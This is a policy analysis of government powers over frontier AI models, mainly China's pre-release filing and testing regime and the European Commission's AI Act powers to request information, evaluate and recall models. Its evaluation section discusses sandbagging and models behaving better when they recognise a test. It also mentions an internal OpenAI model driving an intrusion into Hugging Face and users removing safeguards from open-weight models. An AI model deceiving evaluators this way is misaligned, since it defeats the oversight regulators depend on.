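# Existing legal powers to block, condition or recall frontier AI models

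## What it takes to stop a model

Several governments have legal powers to block the release of an advanced AI model, set conditions on its release, or take it off the market. China and the European Union have these powers in AI laws. The United States has no licensing law for AI models and relies on older statutes on exports, emergencies and national security. Governments care most about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, because those could give the most help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Whether a power works against a frontier model depends at least as much on how the company distributes the model as on the wording of the law.

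### Models, weights and services

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned from huge amounts of text, images or other data and can do many kinds of tasks. This training produces numbers called model weights, which set how strongly the units of the model's network affect one another. A large model has billions of weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

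Most people use a model only through a service built on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. Other companies can build services on the same model, so an order against one service can leave the model in use elsewhere.

A hosted model stays on the servers of its provider, the company or person that supplies a model or AI service under its own name. People use it over the internet through a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The provider can refuse a request, close an account or fix a fault for every user at once. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the provider can also restrict access to the model or retire it if it turns out to pose unacceptable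 risks.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Users can run the model on their own machines, which suits researchers, firms with confidential data and people adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect. But users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction.

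### When a state can step in

The earliest opportunity to stop a model is during training. The long first phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a government can act on the chips and data centres as well as on the developer. But at that stage nobody knows quite what the finished model will be able to do.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model. Much AI law barely applies at this stage. China's main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), do not apply to a company that develops and uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before marketing. Yet a model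 can do damage outside the company without being released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI identified an internal-only research model as the main driver of a 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

In a limited release, the provider gives selected outsiders access to the model. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners its Mythos model, which is strong at finding security flaws. This stage is convenient for a regulator because outside users are producing evidence about the model and the provider can still reach all of them.

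General release makes the model available to anyone, or to any paying customer. Stopping a model after release is more disruptive, because businesses may already rely on it.

The last stage is when copies of the model have spread. An open-weight model reaches this stage on the day it is published, and a hosted model can reach it by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. Determined people will still find a copy. Copies also spread beyond the country whose regulator objects, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as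 a shared international concern.

### Block, condition, withdraw, recall

Blocking a model means forbidding its release or cutting off access to it within a territory. China's Interim Measures provide for cutting off access. If a generative AI service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the national internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against it.

Conditioning a release means allowing it only if the developer meets set requirements, such as testing, safeguards or limits on who can use the model. In June 2026, for example, the US government let Anthropic offer one restricted model to a limited group of vetted users before lifting the restrictions entirely.

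The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product safety law. Suppose a phone maker finds that the AI assistant built into its phones gives dangerous medical advice. Halting shipments would be a withdrawal, which keeps the assistant from new buyers but leaves it running on every phone already sold. Also sending an update that disables the assistant on those phones would be a recall.

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
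|---|---|---|
| Block | The provider never opens access, or closes it to one territory | Effective only before publication |
| Condition | The provider can check users, add filters and tighten both later | Can govern the decision to publish; users can remove safeguards afterwards |
| Withdrawal | The provider shuts off access | Hosting sites delete the files, which slows new downloads |
| Recall | The same shut-off does the job | No one can reach every copy |

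The EU's AI Act uses both product terms, recall and withdrawal, but defines them for AI systems rather than models. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, defines recall as a measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The July 2026 amendment left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. Yet *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The Act doesn't define what that involves once the weights are on thousands of private computers.

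### Six questions about any power

Laws that look alike on paper can differ a good deal in what they do to a developer. Six questions bring the differences out.

1. What triggers the power? China's filing duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which is a test of influence over the public. The US scheme for voluntary review before release uses a classified threshold for cyber capability, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A model could easily meet one test and miss the other.

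2. Who decides? It may be a specialist regulator, a trade ministry, a president or a court. A security agency and a consumer protection agency will look for different dangers in the same model, and they will have different evidence in front of them.

3. What object does the power cover: a model, a service, an export or a product? In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but exempt foreigners' use of the same models through websites, apps and APIs, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. A similar gap has long existed in American law. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that US export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The weights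 of a hosted model never leave the provider's servers, so a control on exporting weights alone would not touch its ordinary users.

4. What can the authority order? Some can only demand corrections at first. Under China's Interim Measures, where no other law sets the penalty, the authorities can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious.

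5. What penalty backs the order? For a provider that fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, *Article 101* of the AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. That is a large sum, though a company could still decide to pay it and carry on, at least for a while.

6. How fast does the power act, and who reviews it? The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order of June 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The European Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and *Recital 169*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the court's review to every decision the Commission takes under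 the Act. Fast powers tend to leave little time for checking whether the facts are right, and a court that rules a year later may be ruling on a model that nobody uses any more.

### Laws written for AI and general powers

China's Interim Measures and the EU's AI Act are specifically about AI. Their drafters could choose when authorities may act, and on what, to suit the technology, and a developer can read in advance what the authorities may demand. But such a law covers only what its definitions include, as the exclusions for internal use show.

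A general power is one created for another purpose that a government applies to AI when the need arises. US export control is the leading example. Such a power is available immediately, without a vote in the legislature, but it may fit AI poorly. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), describe export rules as "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A hosted model produces new text on demand for users who may not be identifiable. A poor fit gives a company grounds to argue in court that the legislature never gave the agency this power.

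*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, probably has the fullest list of candidate powers for the United States. It ranks consumer protection, conditions on federal funding, and powers over defence production, exports and economic emergencies among the most promising. The list is deliberately overinclusive, and some of the powers would probably face serious challenges in court. Even so, the memorandum concludes that existing powers could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Events since then have shown that a single general power can take a model offline within hours, but that is much narrower than running a licensing system.

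### Orders and requests

A binding order is based on a law, and a company that disobeys it faces a penalty. The company can normally challenge the order in court. A company can lawfully refuse a request, but it may feel unable to if the government making the request also has a power that could hurt it.

American practice in 2026 falls in this uncertain area. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a smaller group. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve companies' releases. However, HSF Kramer described the review as "not-so 'voluntary'", and Conner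 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, goes further and argues that companies which decline the tests will probably face retaliation. The June order is only partial evidence for that. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had already given the government an early look at the model. In the government's account, as Rozenshtein relays it, Anthropic later refused a request to fix a weakness or pull the model, and the order came after that refusal. The episode shows that refusing a request can lead to an order, but not that declining the tests would. Cato makes a stronger point when it says that an informal request is difficult to trace and almost impossible to dispute, since there may be no document to put before a judge.

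A measure's force is better judged by what the government can lawfully do to a company that refuses than by the measure's name. Article 93 of the AI Act uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores the request risks fines under Article 101. China's "filing" works in practice as approval before public launch.

### Who holds which powers

China's main power applies before release and covers services offered to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees the filing of generative AI services, and 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, according to its public notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The authorities can also suspend services and obstruct foreign ones, and the proposed export controls would add a power over models leaving the country.

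The EU has no comparable approval stage for general-purpose models. The Commission, working through its AI Office, holds the EU's strongest powers over these models, which apply once a provider has put a model on the European market. National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on sale, can order corrections, withdrawals and recalls. Data protection regulators have separate powers over services that handle personal data.

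In the United States, the power used most directly on a frontier model is the Commerce Department's control over exports with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular export. The president also has powers over economic emergencies and defence production, and federal agencies can refuse to buy from a developer. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

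## China's filing and approval before public release

A company normally has to get its own generative AI model through two rounds of government testing before releasing it to the public in mainland China. The legal basis for this testing is thin. The Interim Measures, which the central government enacted in July 2023, cover the steps before launch in only one of their 24 articles. Article 17 requires providers of certain services to carry out a security assessment and to file their algorithms under a 2022 regulation on recommendation systems, such as video app feeds.

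The 2022 regulation gives a provider ten working days after a service starts to submit its details, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Approval comes from a separate procedure that the CAC runs for large models, in which a company receives its filing number only after officials have tested the model. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, calls the combination "dual filing", and it involves much more work than a developer would expect from reading only the Measures.

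### Which services must file

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to supply text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Offering a model through an API counts as providing a service.

The filing duty is narrower, covering only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which the Measures do not define. A 2018 regulation on security assessments lists forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus anything else that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilise people to act. A chatbot that answers one person's questions in private fits that list poorly, but *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a practitioners' guide to filing by 崔, 范 and colleagues, warns companies not to rely on a narrow reading. According to the guide, a service can meet the test simply by giving the public information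 or interacting with them.

The Measures do not cover research or internal use. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, explains that the regulators clarified this after public comments on an earlier draft, which greatly eased the burden on companies still developing a model. A bank can therefore give a model to its own staff without filing, but it becomes a provider if it puts the same model in its customers' app.

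Developers often misjudge whether a test version needs a filing. According to 崔 and colleagues, the rules contain no exemption for a public beta, so a trial open to anyone who signs up needs one. A trial with a few named partners, like Anthropic's early release of Mythos, would probably not need one.

### From the provincial office to the CAC

A company in Guangdong that has trained its own chatbot starts with the provincial internet office, not with the CAC in Beijing. 崔 and colleagues report that two or three of the company's product, compliance and algorithm staff first attend a preliminary test in person. If the test goes well, the office gives the company the forms.

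The company then puts together six main documents:

- the application form, which covers the model, its training data and its computing resources
- a security assessment report
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also supplies test accounts. Guangdong asks for ten with the company's content filter on and ten with it off. The unfiltered accounts let officials see the model's own answers, including bad ones that the filter might hide.

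The provincial office checks the documents and tests the chatbot. If it finds problems, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again. Once satisfied, the office sends the application to the CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry ministry and the police, and runs its own technical tests. A company that passes gets a filing number and is added to the public list. According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau, companies that fail the CAC's review have to file again.

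It is hard to estimate how long this process takes. 崔 and colleagues allow about five months for the work before submission: one month to prepare data, two to train the model and two to adjust it. The Measures set no deadline for the officials' review, and applicants in Beijing join a queue before their first test. For a developer that releases a new model every few months, an open-ended wait could be a bigger obstacle than the tests.

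An app that directly uses a model someone else has already filed, without changing it, needs only registration. The local internet office handles this lighter procedure, which doesn't require a security assessment report. A company that fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) needs its own full filing if it offers the result to the public.

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had recorded 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The authorities therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of refusals, so these figures can't be used to tell how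 strict the review is.

According to the same notice, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026. Providers update their models constantly, and 崔 and colleagues warn that failing to report a major change counts as a false filing. Either companies file new versions as new services, or most updates reach the public without another government test. I suspect many updates do go out untested by the government, since the technical standard calls only for a new in-house assessment after an important update.

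Local governments also subsidize companies that complete the legally required filing. Hangzhou offers up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a filed model, and Jiaxing offers 1 million yuan.

### The scores a model needs

The technical standard in force since 1 November 2025 is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration, and companies use it to prepare their assessments.

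The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight under violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information

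Testing begins with the training data. If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. People then check at least 4,000 items from the training data, and 96% of those items must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

To test the model itself, the company builds three banks of questions. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the last has at least 500 that it should answer. The last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

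The table applies the pass marks to two versions of an imaginary chatbot.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 931 safe: pass | 948 safe: pass |
| Safe answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe | 918 safe: pass | 940 safe: pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 279 refused (93%): fail | 291 refused (97%): pass |
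| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 6 refused (2%): pass | 21 refused (7%): fail |

Version 1 fails because it answers too many forbidden questions. The developer retrains it to be more careful, and version 2 fails because it refuses too many ordinary questions. A third version that refused 287 questions from the forbidden bank and 12 from the ordinary bank would pass both tests. A model must pass every test, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another.

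*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), already used these pass marks. The 2025 standard adds requirements for models that run on the user's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, keep a keyword filter on the device and be able to send security patches. This gives the provider some of the control over a model on a phone or laptop that it would have over a hosted model, at least while the devices go online.

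It is uncertain how faithfully companies follow these requirements. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, the research centre CSET doubts whether officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### Powers after launch

After a provider files a service, the authorities can still inspect it under Article 19 of the Interim Measures and require the provider to explain its training data, models and algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities.

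The Measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 21, the authorities first apply penalties from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those have no applicable penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or order a correction before ordering suspension, though in serious cases they can order suspension immediately.

China's legislature strengthened the first of those statutes in October 2025. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article that commits the state to monitoring AI risks and supervising AI safety, though it creates no approval procedure. The law's higher penalties matter more to a provider. In the most serious cases, a network operator that fails to stop prohibited content now faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The authorities can also close its website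 or app, or revoke its licence. A large developer could easily afford the fine, but losing the Chinese market would hurt it more.

The documented cases mostly concern small operators that never filed. 崔 and colleagues collect three from 2025:

- A company in Zhejiang offered an app for swapping faces in photos and videos without a security assessment. App stores removed it.
- In Jiangsu, officials found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply.
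- In Shanghai, three websites had taken down AI features on official orders and then put them back without passing an assessment. The city's internet office opened penalty cases against them, its first under the Interim Measures. The same campaign removed 54 apps.

The authorities usually order a provider to correct problems, then have the service removed, with formal penalties for providers that ignore the order. Much of the enforcement happens through app stores, which can cut off a service without any action by its provider. The cases show that the authorities can find and remove unfiled services in bulk. None of the cases involves a frontier model, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a leading developer resisted.

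The Measures contain no special procedure for appealing an order. A company can use China's general procedures to request administrative reconsideration or sue over a penalty such as a suspension. Repeated requests to change an application are harder to contest, because there may be no final refusal to challenge in court.

The CAC and four other agencies issued further rules, covering AI companions, on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final version applies only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", which excludes tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The final version dropped a draft requirement for a human to take over the conversation in emergencies such as a risk of suicide, but it tightened protections for children. One companion-type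 service was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October.

### Foreign models

Under the Measures, a foreign company that serves the mainland public has to meet the same requirements as a Chinese one, though no foreign model is banned by name. Article 20 lets the CAC have other bodies block a foreign service that doesn't comply. Blocking can be very effective against a model hosted abroad, because every use has to cross China's network border.

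App stores are the other barrier. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), another Han Kun analysis, quotes the operator's explanation that the apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China. The operator relied on earlier rules about synthetic media. Foreign models were therefore being excluded before the current filing system existed, and their exclusion did not depend on any finding that ChatGPT was dangerous.

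A foreign company can still enter the market if it accepts Chinese testing. The first products from foreign companies to complete filing were Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant, a Tesla customer service bot and a Volvo assistant. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). An easier route is to build on a Chinese model. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) advises foreign companies that an app that directly uses a filed model will probably need only registration. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells services to such companies, but the advice matches the CAC's description of registration.

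Building on a foreign open-weight model is riskier. The 2024 document from TC260 required providers using someone else's foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) to choose one already filed. The requirement chapters of the 2025 standard omit that rule. But 崔 and colleagues still list using an unfiled foreign open-weight model among the common reasons applications run into trouble, so officials have probably kept the policy.

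### Political content or catastrophic risk

China's regulators test more models before release than any other government's, but they test mostly for content. Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication, conclude that the Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. The standard supports that reading, since its list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. A question about making a nerve agent could come under national security or terrorism, but nothing requires developers to include one.

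The scoring makes this worse, because a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. The main bank needs only 50 questions on any one of the core-values risks. If the bank has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 dangerously and every other question safely would score 97.5%, which is 7.5 points above the pass mark. The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If a bank of 500 has the minimum of 20 questions on a risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96%, which is still a pass. An averaged score may be reasonable for offensive remarks, where one more or less makes little difference, but it is a poor test for weapons risks, where a single useful answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

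*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators already have the authority and capacity to enforce rules on catastrophic risk, because they enforce far more demanding rules on content. They do seem to have the authority, since Article 17 requires a "security assessment" without limiting it to political speech, and the Measures name national security among their aims. I am less sure about capacity. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or break into a network by itself, takes specialists and long experiments, and staff who are good at checking answers about history won't necessarily be able to do it.

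Chinese policy documents have addressed the larger risks for some time. The 2024 TC260 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the requirement chapters of the 2025 standard omitted the passage. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 brought back chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and also covers the spread of open-weight models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the framework a significant evolution but finds the Communist Party's focus on content unchanged. The framework is guidance, so a developer can't fail a filing under it.

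China may adopt stronger measures. A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, proposed international emergency protocols that would include halting a model's deployment, according to AI Safety in China. On 29 June 2026, a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better systems of AI testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concludes that Beijing is "getting ready to gate model releases". Such a gate would be based on what a model can do and would add to the existing one for public services. A general AI law could provide a firmer basis. It is in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared.

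For now, a filing number is good evidence that a chatbot handles politically sensitive questions as the authorities wish, but weak evidence that the model is safe from the risks that worry people about frontier AI. The CAC doesn't publish the questions its experts ask in the second round, so they may already test for some dangerous capabilities, but the published standard doesn't require them to.

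### Publishing weights without a public service

A developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't need to file. The Measures regulate the supply of generated content to the mainland public, and publishing weights supplies no content. The official questions and answers on the Measures, reproduced in the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, confirm that the Measures don't cover developing the technology without offering a service to the mainland public.

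Article 22 defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means", and a regulator might stretch those words to cover downloads. The 2023 rules on synthetic media could also apply, because they extend algorithm filing to companies that give technical support to a public service (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026). A developer that published a model and then helped a video app run it might therefore have to file. The case for requiring filing would be much weaker if the developer only posted the weights.

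The authorities can still put pressure on most Chinese developers of open-weight models, because companies such as DeepSeek also run public chatbots. A company that depends on its chatbot, its app store listing and local subsidies has good reason to heed an informal warning about its weights. Anyone in China who downloads the model and builds a public service on it must also file or register. But the filing rules would let a developer publish the weights on the day training ends and apply for its chatbot's filing afterwards. By then, people abroad could be running the model without any Chinese approval. The export controls that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 might close this gap for models containing restricted technology.

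## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

A developer can launch a frontier model in the EU without anyone's approval. The AI Act puts duties on the developer, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can investigate, demand changes and, as a last resort, ask the developer to take the model off the EU market.

*Article 88* of the Act gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A national authority worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act. The AI Office does the work but has no separate legal identity. Under a definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, references to the Office count as references to the Commission.

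The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its model into its own product and places that product on the market has normally placed the model on the market too. The rules therefore normally cover a company that offers only a chatbot and keeps its model private.

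### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²³ training operations, plus the ability to generate language or images, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports. The strictest duties apply to systemic-risk models. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

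A common rule of thumb is that training computation is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. With half as many weights and the same data, it would fall below the threshold, at 0.6 × 10²⁵.

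Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. A provider that has planned a very large training run may therefore have to notify before the run ends. The notification gives the AI Office early warning, but the provider doesn't have to wait for a set period or a reply before launch.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The criteria listed in a European Commission question-and-answer document include the results of capability tests, the number of users, scalability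 and access to tools. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is presumed to have a large market reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Designation matters because computation is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large one's ability with far less computation. The developer has no duty to notify the Commission of such a model, so the Commission would have to discover it before designating it.

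### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they are systemic-risk models. Article 54 requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

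For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds duties to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. This covers weapons and cyberattacks far better than China's 31 content risks do. But the Act sets no pass marks like China's requirement that a model refuse 95% of the forbidden questions. Developers in the EU have to show that their own tests and safeguards were good enough.

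The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Providers can use this voluntary document, finished in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories promise, among other things, to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

The Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the Code, because the Code isn't law. But it can use a broken commitment as evidence that the provider failed in its duties under Article 55, and under Article 101 it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing also affects how closely the AI Office scrutinises a provider. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines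 and tells other providers to expect more requests for information.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, falls in this group. The extra time matters less at the frontier, where developers replace their models every few months.

### Requests for information

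Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the scientific panel justifies the need, it can have the Commission send a request on its behalf. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible for it.

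In practice, the Commission has added a gentler first stage that Article 91 doesn't require. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission titled its first letters "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the company risks a fine only if it doesn't answer that one either.

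The Commission can also get information from companies that build on a model, which have the right under Article 89 to complain about its provider. They may well hesitate, because the provider could charge them more or cut off their access. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final procedural rules protect business secrets but do not guarantee that confidentiality.

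### Evaluations with access to the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Office can test a model to check compliance if the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks if the model is classed as having them. Risk investigations typically follow an alert from the scientific panel, but the Office can start one without an alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

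The Act mentions access through an API, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what that last phrase covers: the weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity where the integrity of the test requires it.

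CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, objected to this in the draft. It wanted API access to come first and argued that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty to keep the model secure. Uuk supported the wide access because tests through an API can miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. He cites METR, an independent evaluator, which described its test of OpenAI's o3 model as "not robust to sandbagging".

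Uuk's point has become stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. A test run through an API shows only how the model behaved during that test, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested. But CCIA Europe is right about security, because stolen weights can't be recovered and each inspector with access to them adds another way they could leak. The final rules require the Commission to assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them, but set no minimum standard.

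### What Article 93 lets the Commission ask for

Article 93, in the text published by the European Commission, opens with the words "Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request providers to" and then lists three kinds of measure:

- to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
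- to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider for a better filter, but the text does not require one before it asks the provider to remove the whole model. The first item also omits the safety duties of Article 55, so the Commission would normally need an evaluation before requesting new safeguards.

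EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a provider facing withdrawal of its model would surely argue that the Commission had acted too soon. A court would probably ask why a safeguard wouldn't have been enough. In practice the Commission would be wise to evaluate the model first, unless the danger was obvious.

The word "request" is also weaker than one would expect for a recall power. However, a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), an unofficial online edition of EU law, supports a strict reading because it describes these requests as a means of making the duties "enforceable". The Commission can back its requests with fines, but it can't switch a model off itself. Nor can it use these provisions to make app stores, cloud companies or network operators cut off a provider that refuses, whereas Chinese regulators can compel them to do so.

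Another difficulty is that the Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal cover AI systems but not models. Its definition of "making available on the market", quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers both. The legally safest option for the Commission would therefore be to request a restriction on making the model available. That would be enough for a hosted model and would not affect users outside the EU. A court would probably still give "recall" some meaning for models, since the word would otherwise have no effect in Article 93.

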